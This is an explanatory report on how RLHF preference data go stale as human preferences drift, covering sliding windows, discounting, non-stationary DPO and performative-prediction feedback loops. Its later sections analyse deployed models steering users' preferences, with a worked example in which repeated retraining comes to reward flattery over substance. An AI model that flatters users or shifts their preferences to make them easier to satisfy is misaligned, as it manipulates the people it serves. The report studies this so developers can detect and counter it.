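# Recollecting Preference Data to Keep Up with Changing Human Preferences

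## Preference data, the assumption of fixed preferences, and what recollection changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on human judgments. Developers use it for chat assistants such as ChatGPT because nobody can write a formula for what makes one reply clearer or kinder than another, but most people can compare two replies and pick one. Records of these choices are called preference data. They come from particular people at a particular time, but developers keep training on them and serving the resulting models long afterwards. The standard method assumes that the preferences behind the data stay fixed, which is known as the stationarity assumption. When preferences change, the obvious remedy is recollection, which means gathering new preference data at intervals and retraining on it, though how well this works depends on why the new data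 differ from the old.

### From comparisons to an assistant

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic three-step pipeline, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a language model that can only continue a text, and fine-tune it on example questions and answers until it replies to what people ask. Next they collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how highly people would rate it. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes many answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

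Each comparison records a prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. Some interfaces collect more detail, such as Anthropic's early one, which had an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, though the training kept only which answer was preferred. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that professional workforces following detailed instructions produce the datasets for the most popular models, and that some products also ask their users to choose between two answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating such labels as ground truth, since people give them under time pressure and in a cultural setting, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

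RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers and correct answers stay correct when people's preferences change. They also use AI models for some of the judging, though Lambert describes the proportion as unknown for the latest systems. An AI judge does not follow people's changing preferences unless somebody updates it, so stale preferences remain a problem with this method.

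### The Bradley-Terry model and the missing variable

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and a much higher reward for A gives nearly 100%. Lambert derives the training rule from this in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. The developer looks for the reward model that makes the raters' choices most probable, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

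Raters might compare pairs of answers, one short and one long, that contain the same facts. If half pick the short answer, the best-fitting difference in reward is 0. If 60% do, it is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The reinforcement learning step can enlarge this seemingly small change. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, which is τ times a measure of distance from the starting model. At the exact optimum, the odds of a short answer over a long one are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(0.41/τ). With an illustrative τ of 0.1, the factor is about 58, so a model that began by writing short and long answers equally often would end by writing short ones about 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, but the potential size of this effect is why a shift of ten percentage points among raters deserves attention.

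The reward in the formula depends on the prompt and the answer, and on nothing else. It has no variable for the date, and none for the person judging. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model thereby builds in stationarity, and they use a version with time put back:

P(A beats B at time t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t)).

Without the time variable t, an algorithm cannot represent a change in preferences, so it treats conflicts between old and new judgments as label errors. Suppose half the raters prefer the short answers in January and 60% do in July, and a developer pools equal-sized batches from the two months. The pooled share is 55% and the fitted difference in reward is 0.20, so the model is wrong for both months.

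Reinforcement learning has the same gap. Its theory developed around games and machines, where a given action in a given situation earns a fixed return. But human preferences, Lambert writes in the textbook, "constantly drift throughout their experiences." Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that the drift occurs during labeling as well as after it, which is a problem for the common practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

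### Five reasons why a new batch can differ from an old one

In the same example, a company collects 1,000 comparisons between short and long answers in January, and raters choose the short one 500 times. In July it collects another 1,000, and raters choose the short one 600 times. At least five different histories could have produced these two counts.

One is **policy shift**, a change in the answers the model produces ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model under training). Perhaps the assistant's long answers had become padded by July. In that case, the raters' taste hasn't changed, but they are comparing worse long answers, and the share would return to 50% if the company showed them the January pairs again. Policy shift also makes the old reward model less reliable, because it has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025),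 in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that adding more of the old data may not help. If the reward model is too simple to match human judgment exactly, its best fit on the original model's answers is generally not its best fit on the new model's answers.

The oldest reason for recollection is that the model changes during training, so a reward model fitted to its earlier answers can become unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes collecting new labels on the model's answers throughout training and retraining the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. The new labels were important for summarization but not for simpler style tasks. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls new labels the usual solution, but notes that training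 too long between rounds leads the model to answers that the reward model scores unreliably, while training too briefly wastes information in the labels. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise describes repeated rounds in which the previous reward model no longer fits and the developer must retrain it from scratch.

Ackermann and colleagues offer a cheaper alternative. They reweight each old comparison by how much more likely the current model is than the original model to write those two answers. The weight is a ratio of two probabilities, and both include the probability that a human prefers the winning answer as a factor, so it cancels. This is valid only if human preferences have stayed the same. Reweighting can therefore replace recollection when only the policy has shifted, but it does not correct for changes in people's preferences.

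**Outside drift** is a change in people's preferences that would have happened without the AI system. For example, many of the raters may have started reading on their phones between January and July, and come to prefer short answers as a result. Son and colleagues name new information, social influence and cultural trends as sources of drift. They also include changes in the demographics of the people asked, but these are better treated separately because they can happen without anyone changing their mind.

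**AI-induced drift** is a change in people's preferences caused by using deployed AI systems or living among them. In this history, the company's assistant has given mostly short answers since January, and its users have grown so used to them that they now find long answers tiresome. If the company had never released the assistant, the share would still be 50%. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related loop, "auto-induced distributional shift", in which the reward model influences the assistant and the assistant determines the data for the next reward model. That loop can work solely by changing which answers raters compare, even if nobody's preferences change. AI-induced drift adds a second route by changing the raters' preferences. It produces the same batch totals as outside drift, 500 in January and 600 in July.

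The mix of raters may have changed instead. Suppose younger raters choose the short answer 70% of the time and older ones 30%. With equal numbers of each, the short answer's overall share is 50%. If the July vendor supplies three younger raters for every older one, the share rises to 60% even though no individual's preference has changed. Because the Bradley-Terry formula has no variable for the person, a reward model fits this shift as a change in the quality of the answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) treats the two failures together, describing human preferences as "neither homogeneous nor static", and notes that data from people new to the system typically requires a new or retrained reward model.

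The remaining explanation is chance. If the true share had stayed at 50% and the company had collected 100 comparisons each time instead of 1,000, the two batches would differ by ten points or more in either direction about 18% of the time. With 1,000 in each batch, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times. These figures assume that every comparison is independent, which is not quite true when one rater supplies dozens of them, so real batches carry less information than their size suggests.

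Individual raters are also inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six comparisons in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, the answer to a repeated comparison changed 6–20% of the time on average. Purely random errors tend to hide a shift in preferences more than create one. If raters pick the wrong answer by accident one time in ten, a true shift from 50% to 60% appears as a shift from 50% to 58%. But Keswani and colleagues doubt that the changes were all random, because they were more frequent in comparisons that a person found difficult and among people who weighed more features of the patients. Some participants seemed to be settling on a simpler rule as they went along, though their choices alone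 did not show whether this was fatigue or a considered view taking shape.

### The three parts of the remedy

Recollection, as its advocates would run it, combines short retraining cycles, fresh rater pools and time stamps. Each part is aimed at different causes.

Short cycles address both policy shift and outside drift. If the share of people preferring short answers rises evenly from 50% to 60% over six months, a company that retrains only at the start will be off by ten points at the end. One that retrains monthly will never be off by more than about 1.7 points, ignoring collection delays and sampling error. Monthly retraining is feasible in principle because data vendors already deliver in weekly batches. To address policy shift, raters must also judge answers from the current model or a close relative, because new ratings of last year's answers don't help the reward model score this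 year's. With a fixed budget, shorter cycles also increase the sampling error in each month's estimate. Spreading 1,200 comparisons over six months leaves 200 per month, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, twice the monthly change the company is trying to track.

A fresh rater pool, meaning newly recruited people for each round, removes habits that raters pick up from the labeling work itself, such as the simplified rules that Keswani and colleagues saw some participants adopt. It can also keep the mix of raters steady if the company recruits to the same demographic targets each time, but replacing raters with whoever the vendor has available may change the mix. The larger hope is that new raters will be free of AI-induced drift, but this holds only for unexposed raters, people whom the system in question has not influenced. Somebody recruited in July may well have been using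 the assistant since January.

Time stamps add the t that the Bradley-Terry formula lacks, and are meant to address outside drift. When every comparison has a date, a developer can see that 50% and 60% belong to different months instead of averaging them to 55%, and can give recent judgments more weight in training. However, a date does not show why preferences changed. The July comparisons have the same stamp whether phones or the assistant changed people's minds. None of the three parts reduces chance variation, either. Only more or better comparisons can do that, and favoring recent data means relying on fewer of them.

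Recollecting preference data is least reliable as a remedy when the AI itself causes the drift. When the causes are external, preferences change regardless of what the developer does, and a sample is recent enough if they change little between collection and the next retraining. When the deployed model is changing preferences, even a sample that perfectly describes today's users may partly reflect what they learned to like from the previous model, and the model trained on that sample will influence the next one. The empirical question is therefore when a recent enough sample makes it harmless to assume that preferences are fixed.

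## How often data must be renewed when preferences drift for outside reasons

When preferences drift for outside reasons, using older comparisons gives a developer more data, but some of it no longer reflects what people prefer. The best balance between recency and quantity depends mainly on how fast preferences change and how many comparisons arrive each month. For a single preference, a short calculation can find this balance.

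### Stale data against scarce data

Suppose the share of raters who prefer short answers rises by v a month, the company collects m comparisons a month, and it estimates today's share by averaging the last w months. The comparisons in this window are w/2 months old on average, so the estimate lags behind the current share by vw/2. It also has a sampling error. A single comparison has variance s², which is about 0.25 when the share is near 50%, and averaging mw comparisons divides this by mw. The expected squared error is the sum of the two parts:

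E(w) = (vw/2)² + s²/(mw).

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is least where the derivative is zero, which gives

w³ = 2s²/(mv²).

With 1,000 comparisons a month and a drift of 1 percentage point a month (v = 0.01), w³ is 5, so the best window is about 1.7 months and the typical error (the square root of E) is about 1.5 points. If the drift is 0.1 point a month, the best window is about 8 months and the error about 0.7 points. These numbers illustrate the trade-off for an invented question with perfectly steady drift and are not evidence of how fast real preferences move. Few measurements of that speed exist because, as Keswani and colleagues note, applications often rely on a single snapshot of people's preferences.

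An error of 1.5 points can still matter after reinforcement learning. Near 50%, it corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.06. With the illustrative τ of 0.1 used earlier, an assistant that should write short and long answers equally often would write nearly two short answers for every long one.

Because of the cube in the formula, extra data reduces the error less than it would if preferences were fixed. Halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons per month under steady drift, rather than four, because the window must also be shortened. When the budget is small, older data is worth keeping even if preferences move quickly. The company that collected 200 comparisons a month while the share rose from 50% to 60% over six months would do best with a window of about two months. Its error would be 3.0 points, compared with 3.6 if it used only the latest month.

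The same exponents appear in more general results. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) assume that an average moves by at most Δ in either direction from one period to the next, with one observation per period. Apart from logarithmic factors, averaging the last k periods gives an error of at most about (k − 1)Δ + √(1/k). This bound is smallest when k is of order Δ^(−2/3), which gives an error of order Δ^(1/3). Earlier work had shown that no method can achieve a better order of error.

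A reward model has to learn many preferences at once, which takes more data than estimating one share. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives the corresponding result for a classifier, a model that sorts items into two classes. The result depends on the classifier's VC dimension, ν, which measures its flexibility in fitting different patterns of labels. The best window is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) and the error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), so multiplying ν by eight doubles both. The windows calculated above are therefore probably too short for a real reward model.

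### The age of the model in service

The errors given so far are those at the moment of training. Once a model has been in service for *a* months, its lag has grown from *vw*/2 to *v*(*w*/2 + *a*). At a drift of 1 point a month, a model replaced monthly gains a full point of lag by the end of its service, while a model replaced weekly gains 0.23 points. Moving from monthly to weekly cycles reduces the lag by at most 0.77 points, and by about 0.4 points on average over the life of a model. At a drift of 0.1 point a month, the reduction is less than 0.08 points.

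A company that retrains weekly can still use data from earlier weeks. With a window of 1.7 months, it would use each comparison in about seven successive models. Training on the newest week alone would make the model worse, because it would leave about 230 comparisons and a sampling error of 3.3 points, more than twice the error of the best window.

Delays before release also add to the lag. *When to Retrain* (2026), which is about models that work on continuous streams of data, such as fraud detectors, points out that the old model keeps making predictions until the new one is ready. If preferences drift by 1 point a month and training and safety checks take a month, the delay adds 1 point of lag, however short the retraining cycle is. Shortening the checks by three weeks would remove about 0.7 points of lag throughout every model's life, while retraining weekly instead of monthly would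 remove about 0.4 points on average.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of the mistakes an older model makes, and derives upper limits on how many retrainings are worthwhile. In the simplest version of this trade-off, preferences drift v points per month, each retraining costs C, and each point of lag costs k per month. A cycle of L months then costs C/L + kvL/2 per month, which is lowest when L = √(2C/(kv)). If preferences drift ten times more slowly, the company should wait about three times as long between retrainings. According to *When to Retrain*, companies commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when a more elaborate rule does better.

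### Sliding windows and discounting

A sliding window gives every comparison full weight until it reaches a certain age, and none afterwards. Exponential discounting reduces the weight gradually, multiplying it by a discount factor γ at each time step. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the window as a discount of 100% on everything older than its limit.

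Both methods are well established in the theory of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, compare the average of the last few payoffs with the discounted average

Σ γ^(t−s) X_s / Σ γ^(t−s),

where X_s is the payoff at time s and t is the present. They studied payoffs that stay constant for a while and then jump at unknown moments. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best option at the time. Garivier and Moulines proved that both methods keep regret within a logarithmic factor of the lowest achievable.

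Discounting and the window work equally well in the short-answer example under steady drift. If comparisons arrive evenly and their discounted average age is h months, the lag is vh and the sampling variance is s²/(2mh). Substituting h = w/2 gives the window formula. At a drift of 1 point a month, the best h is about 0.85 months, so a comparison loses half its weight every 18 days. This corresponds to a discount factor γ of 0.31 per month or 0.76 per week, so a value of γ means little unless its time step is also given.

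The methods respond differently to a sudden change. Suppose everybody's preferences change on one day, and the company uses either a window of w months or a discount with the same average age. After w/2 months, comparisons from before the change still have half the weight under the window and 37% under discounting. After w months, they have no weight under the window and 14% under discounting.

Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, describe another strategy, restarting, in which the learner discards all its data at set intervals. A company does this when it trains each new model only on its newest batch of data. Wang and colleagues note that many real environments change gradually, and that discounting older data can then work better in practice than restarting.

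Theorists have found it harder to prove how well discounting works. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, used exponential weights to "smoothly forget the past" in problems where the payoff is a weighted sum of an option's features. They reported total regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds for a given amount of drift. Other researchers later found a gap in the proof, and Wang and colleagues give the repaired order for the same algorithm as T^(3/4). Under this weaker guarantee, the bound on average loss is proportional to the fourth root of the drift per round instead of the cube root.

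### Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization

Son and colleagues apply discounting to the training of AI assistants. They start from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, an answer's reward is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the assistant's probability of writing it to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can calculate the difference in their rewards from the two models' probabilities.

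Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO) minimizes the loss

L(θ) = −Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(hᵢ),

where

hᵢ = τ log[π_θ(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π_ref(aᵢ|xᵢ)] − τ log[π_θ(a′ᵢ|xᵢ) / π_ref(a′ᵢ|xᵢ)].

In comparison i, a rater at time step tᵢ preferred answer aᵢ to answer a′ᵢ for prompt xᵢ. The present time step is T. π_θ is the probability that the assistant, with adjustable parameters θ, writes a given answer, and π_ref is the same probability for the starting model. The term hᵢ is the difference in reward between the two answers, and −log σ(hᵢ) is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, which is large when the assistant ranks the rejected answer higher. The factor in front is the only addition to DPO. It equals 1 for comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, γ for comparisons one step older, γ² for the step before that, and so on. As γ approaches 1, the loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

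With a monthly γ of 0.8, for example, January's comparisons would have about 0.26 times the weight of July's. The fitted share for short answers would be 58%, which is closer to July's 60% than the 55% that simple pooling would give.

To prove a guarantee for this method, Son and colleagues limit how much preferences can change in total. They write θ*_t for the d parameters of the best assistant at time t, and assume

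Σ ‖θ*_{t+1} − θ*_t‖ ≤ B_T, summing over t = 1, …, T − 1.

The total distance that the best parameters move, summed over all steps, is at most B_T. The change may be gradual or happen all at once. B_T limits the length of the path, so a preference that moves five points and then returns counts as much toward this limit as one that moves ten points in a single direction.

The recommended discount factor is

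γ = 1 − (B_T / (dT))^(1/2).

When preferences drift more per time step, γ should be smaller so that old data is discounted faster. A model with more parameters needs a larger γ because estimating them takes more data. In the theory's synthetic simulation, there are 8 parameters (d) and about 100 time steps (T), and the best parameters move a total distance of about 3.1. The formula gives a γ of about 0.94, or a memory of roughly 16 steps.

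Regret in this setting is the difference in expected reward at time T between the best assistant and the one that NS-DPO trains. With high probability, its order is at most

R_T = Õ(d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)),

where n is the number of comparisons and Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters and to the square root of the total drift, and it falls with the fourth root of the amount of data. If the total drift stays the same, halving the bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons. Standard bounds for fixed preferences fall with the square root of n, so there four times as many are enough.

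The proof splits the estimation error into a learning error, from having finite data, and a tracking error, from the movement of the true parameters. These correspond to scarcity and staleness in the window calculation. The theorem assumes that the number of comparisons per time step stays between fixed limits, so a larger n means a longer history, during which preferences may have drifted further. Under steady drift, B_T grows in proportion to n and the bound grows like n^(1/4). The longer inequality from which the bound is derived keeps the two errors separate and levels off instead, so neither version shrinks. The window calculation also has a minimum error that a longer history cannot reduce. If the estimate should use only the last two months of data, ten years of older comparisons do not improve it.

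For this guarantee to improve with more data, total drift must grow more slowly than the square root of n, for instance because changes are rare. The theorem also assumes a simplified assistant that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. The prompts and the starting model stay the same, so the theorem does not account for policy shift. The bound applies at time T, before the assistant starts to become outdated in use.

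### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The formula for γ requires B_T, which Son and colleagues treat as a known constant. The discount factor in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) also requires a limit on total change, V_T. It is γ = 1 − K^(−1/3)(T/V_T)^(−2/3), where K is the number of options. Wang and colleagues write that the standard window, discount and restart algorithms for linear bandits all need the total drift as an input before they start.

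A company cannot easily measure the drift from its own data. With 1,000 comparisons a month, the difference between two monthly shares has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too large to detect a drift of 1 point a month. Fitting a straight line to five months of data would reduce the standard error to about half a point a month, if the drift had stayed steady. To measure a drift of 0.1 point a month with the same relative precision, the company would need nearly two years of data.

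The company can instead guess the rate of drift. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, when the company picks the best window for its guess, which may differ from the true rate.

| True drift | Window of 1.7 months | Window of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 point a month | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Underestimating the drift increases the error more than overestimating it here, so a company that is unsure should lean towards the shorter window. Moderate mistakes add less error. A window twice as long as the best one increases the error by 29%, and a window half as long increases it by 19%.

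Some methods choose the window from the data. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the most recent observation and keeps doubling the sample as long as the older and newer data differ by no more than a margin for chance. If short answers win 60% of the latest 1,000 comparisons but 55% of the latest 2,000, the difference is about four times what chance would typically produce, and a simple version of the rule would stop at 1,000. The published algorithm uses a wider margin so that its proof covers every sample size. Its error is within a constant factor of what a developer who knew the drift in advance could guarantee by picking the best window.

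Han and colleagues use similar comparisons between windows, and extend the method to choosing among trained models. A developer could train several models on windows of different lengths, compare them in pairs on recent data, and advance the winner of each pair to the next round. In bandit theory, Wang and colleagues describe one algorithm that learns the total drift as it runs, and another, MASTER, that restarts when a detector finds too much change. *ANACONDA* (2022) addresses the problem for bandits that learn from pairwise preferences, and argues that a change between two poor options should hardly count because the best choice remains the same. Total drift, B_T, is a crude measure in this respect because it includes every movement of the parameters, even those that don't affect which answer is best.

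### The assumption that the model does not cause the drift

These calculations and guarantees apply to drift that would happen whichever model the developer deployed. Han and colleagues assume that each batch of data arrives "independently of the history", and Mazzetto and Upfal also require independent observations. Son and colleagues attribute the changes to external factors and train once on a fixed dataset, so their assistant cannot influence the comparisons it learns from.

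The window calculation assumes that the drift speed v doesn't depend on the window w or the cycle length, so the company can be sure that a shorter cycle will reduce the lag. If each release also moves users' preferences towards the new model's habits, v depends on the model, which depends on the previous data. Retraining weekly instead of monthly then exposes people to about four times as many releases, which may change how fast their preferences move or where they end up. The company also can't fix the total drift B_T in advance, because its own releases add to it.

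An adaptive window might still estimate the current share accurately, but that share would include any preferences users had picked up from earlier models.

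## What retraining converges to when the model shapes its own data

If users pick up preferences from a model, each retraining uses data that the previous release helped produce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this loop mathematically. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a traffic app that predicts a clear road can send enough drivers there to congest it. A reward model can be performative too, because its predictions determine which answers the assistant shows people.

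### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues study a setting in which the deployed model affects the distribution of the data. A developer releases a model, collects the resulting data, fits the next model to only those data, and repeats. A model is stable if retraining on the data that result from its release gives the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each model is measured on the data that result from its own release.

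Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same arithmetic applies to the choice between short and long answers. Suppose 60% of users would choose the short answer without AI influence, and each point the model forecasts above 50% adds 0.3 points to the actual share. A model that forecasts 60% raises the share to 63%. The next model forecasts 63% and raises the share to 63.9%. Repeated retraining converges to 64.3%, where the forecast equals the actual share.

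That model is stable, but the optimal model forecasts 75%, which is too high because the actual share would then be 67.5%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.225 instead of 0.230, because lopsided choices are easier to predict than even ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish two ways to reach a low error. Learning fits the model to people as they are, while steering moves people to where they are easier to predict. An "optimal" model in this theory is therefore optimal only by the chosen measure of error, and need not be good for its users.

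Retraining converges to a single stable model if the data depend weakly enough on the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved this under a condition on three quantities: how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount, how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, and how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit. If the product of the first two is smaller than the third, each retraining reduces the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion. In the example above, 30% of the distance remains after each round.

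Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose all users choose the long answer when the model forecasts that at least 50% of them will choose the short one, and all choose the short answer otherwise. A developer who always retrains on the newest batch will forecast 100% for the short answer, then 0%, then 100% again, and no stable model exists.

### Why new data do not expose a poor stable model

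A stable model is by definition the best fit to its newest data, so a company that tests it on fresh comparisons finds nothing to correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) add that a developer can check whether a model is stable using that model's data alone, but must know what data every other model would have induced to confirm that it is optimal.

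The gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that the only stable model can be the worst one available, even when retraining reliably converges to it. In a simple version of their example, the model is a single number m, the data settle at z = 0.75m, and the loss is m²/2 − mz. For any fixed z, the loss is lowest at m = z. Each retraining therefore reduces m by a quarter, and the model approaches 0. But once the data respond to m, the loss is m²/2 − 0.75m² = −m²/4, which is highest at 0, so every retraining makes the result worse.

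Adding z²/2 to this loss turns it into an ordinary squared error, (m − z)²/2. Retraining still produces the same data and the same sequence of models, because the data are already fixed when the developer fits each new model. But the loss after deployment is now m²/32, which makes 0 the best model instead of the worst. Whether 0 is best or worst therefore depends on whether the developer cares where the data end up, which retraining does not take into account.

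Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if people respond weakly to the model and the loss doesn't vary too steeply with the data. Miller and colleagues reply that the bound on this distance can be larger than the whole range of possible models. In their example, retraining stops converging when the model's influence on the data reaches a certain strength, but the stable model becomes the worst possible one at half that strength. Between these two strengths, a developer would see the models converge while the loss rose to its maximum. Miller and colleagues conclude that a developer has to estimate how the data change in response to different models and account for this when choosing one.

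If people respond strongly, a single stable model may not exist, or there may be no known efficient way to find one. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by letting the developer pick at random among released versions. They prove that a mixture of versions becomes stable if the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. This holds however people respond, even if their response depends on every earlier release. With the contrary users, for example, a developer who refits on all past data makes smaller and smaller swings around 50%. The developer may have to release a great many versions first, a practical drawback that *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses. A stable mixture is still only a good fit to data that its own versions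 induced, so it can be as poor as a single stable model.

### A stable signal with feedback added

These results cover almost any kind of response, and so reveal little about where a particular loop ends. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a narrower case that a reader can follow by hand. Suppose the average rating of an answer is s + b × (the deployed model's prediction). The stable signal, s, is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of the answer. The feedback strength, b, is how much of the prediction reappears in the new ratings. With plenty of data, a flexible model trained on squared error predicts the average rating, so

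next model = s + b × current model.

If b lies between −1 and 1, the models converge to s/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that value by b. Hardt shows that the same rule holds for models trained on yes-or-no choices if s and b act on the log-odds. The rule therefore also applies to Bradley-Terry reward models, where the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are the difference between their rewards.

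Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on an item's quality. Each retrained model is then 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × current model. Repeated retraining converges to quality, although removing 90% of the first ranking's influence takes about 22 rounds.

With b above 1, the scores would grow without limit. Hardt prevents this with a penalty of p times the squared prediction, which changes the rule to

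next model = (s + b × current model) / (1 + p).

The models now converge to s/(1 + p − b) as long as b is positive and less than 1 + p. If b is 3 and p is 6, for example, each answer's score converges to a quarter of its stable signal. Developers usually add penalties like this to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty limits the feedback.

The absolute scores are wrong, but the proportions between them are right, so the model ranks the answers as the stable signal would. Hardt calls this recovering the direction of the signal. For an assistant, the developer can compensate for the lost scale by adjusting τ, the reinforcement learning step's penalty for moving away from the starting model, because halving every difference in reward has the same effect on that step as doubling τ. So if b is the same for everything the model scores, repeated recollection can recover what people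 value even when most of each new batch reflects the previous model.

### When feedback differs between traits

The value of b may differ between the things a model scores. For example, people may get used to praise from an assistant and come to miss it, while wanting correct information about as much as before. Hardt also analyzes feedback that varies in this way. Each score then converges to its own s/(1 − b), and the resulting ranking can differ from the ranking by the stable signal.

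Take two traits with invented values. Substance has a stable signal of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.2. Flattery has a stable signal of only 0.5, but a feedback strength of 0.7. Starting from a model that gives no weight to either, retraining produces these weights:

| Round | Substance | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Limit | 1.25 | 1.67 |

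The first model gives substance twice the weight of flattery, as uninfluenced people do. By round 4, the model gives flattery more weight than substance. At the limit, users give flattery a weight of 1.67, of which 0.5 is their original taste and 1.17 comes from the model, and the model predicts their ratings perfectly. Restarting from a clean model would not help, because the limits don't depend on the starting point. Calling this model worse than the first assumes that s is the right standard. A company could object that it should serve the users it has now.

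A large enough penalty restores the original order. The limits become 1/(0.8 + p) for substance and 0.5/(0.3 + p) for flattery, which are equal when p is 0.2. When p is 0.5, they are 0.77 and 0.63, so substance is ahead again, but by much less than the original two to one. The ratio approaches two to one only as p grows without limit. The developer must know s and b to tell whether a given penalty is large enough. Hardt shows how to estimate b from three successive models if nothing else changes between them.

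The penalty works only if users encounter less flattery. Suppose the company sets p to 0.5, which shrinks newly fitted scores by a third, and then lowers τ by a third to keep the assistant's behavior as pronounced as before. If users respond to the behavior, the two adjustments cancel exactly, so the rule for the behavior is again s + b × current and retraining leads to flattery as before.

Hardt's other method rescales the whole set of scores to a fixed total size after each round. With uniform feedback, this recovers the direction of the stable signal however strong the feedback is. With unequal feedback, Hardt's proof requires that the feedback leave that direction unchanged, but here the feedback changes it. In the two-trait example, rescaling keeps substance ahead, but flattery ends up with 82% of substance's weight instead of 50%.

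Changing who gives the ratings affects b directly. Ratings from people unexposed to the assistant contain s and no feedback, so b for the whole batch falls in proportion to their share of the raters. In this example, substance stays ahead at the limit if more than about 17% of the raters are unexposed. Recruiting new raters who already use the assistant would leave b unchanged.

Feedback also makes recollection slower to track outside drift. Suppose a public scandal about flattering chatbots reduces the stable signal for flattery from 0.5 to 0.2. The limit falls from 1.67 to 0.67, but each retraining closes only 30% of the remaining gap, so closing 90% of the original gap takes seven rounds, compared with one round without feedback.

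### Whether shorter cycles speed up the loop

The table measures time in retraining rounds. If users respond fully to each model before the next one arrives, flattery overtakes substance after four months of monthly retraining or four weeks of weekly retraining.

If users respond slowly, retraining more often makes much less difference. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic theory has no memory, so it treats people as reacting to each model as if it were the first. Modelling slow habits requires a version in which the response builds up over time. Suppose users' preferences move gradually towards the level that b implies for the current model, covering half the remaining distance every three months. Flattery then overtakes substance in the 17th month under monthly retraining and after about 15 months under weekly retraining. Even continuous retraining would bring this forward by less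 than another month, because the timing depends mostly on how quickly people adjust.

The final weights are the same in both cases, and the cycle length affects only how soon the model reaches them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe a choice between releasing a model after every small update and collecting more data before each release. Frequent releases work well when the model affects the data only weakly. When the effect is stronger, less frequent releases converge faster but require more data.

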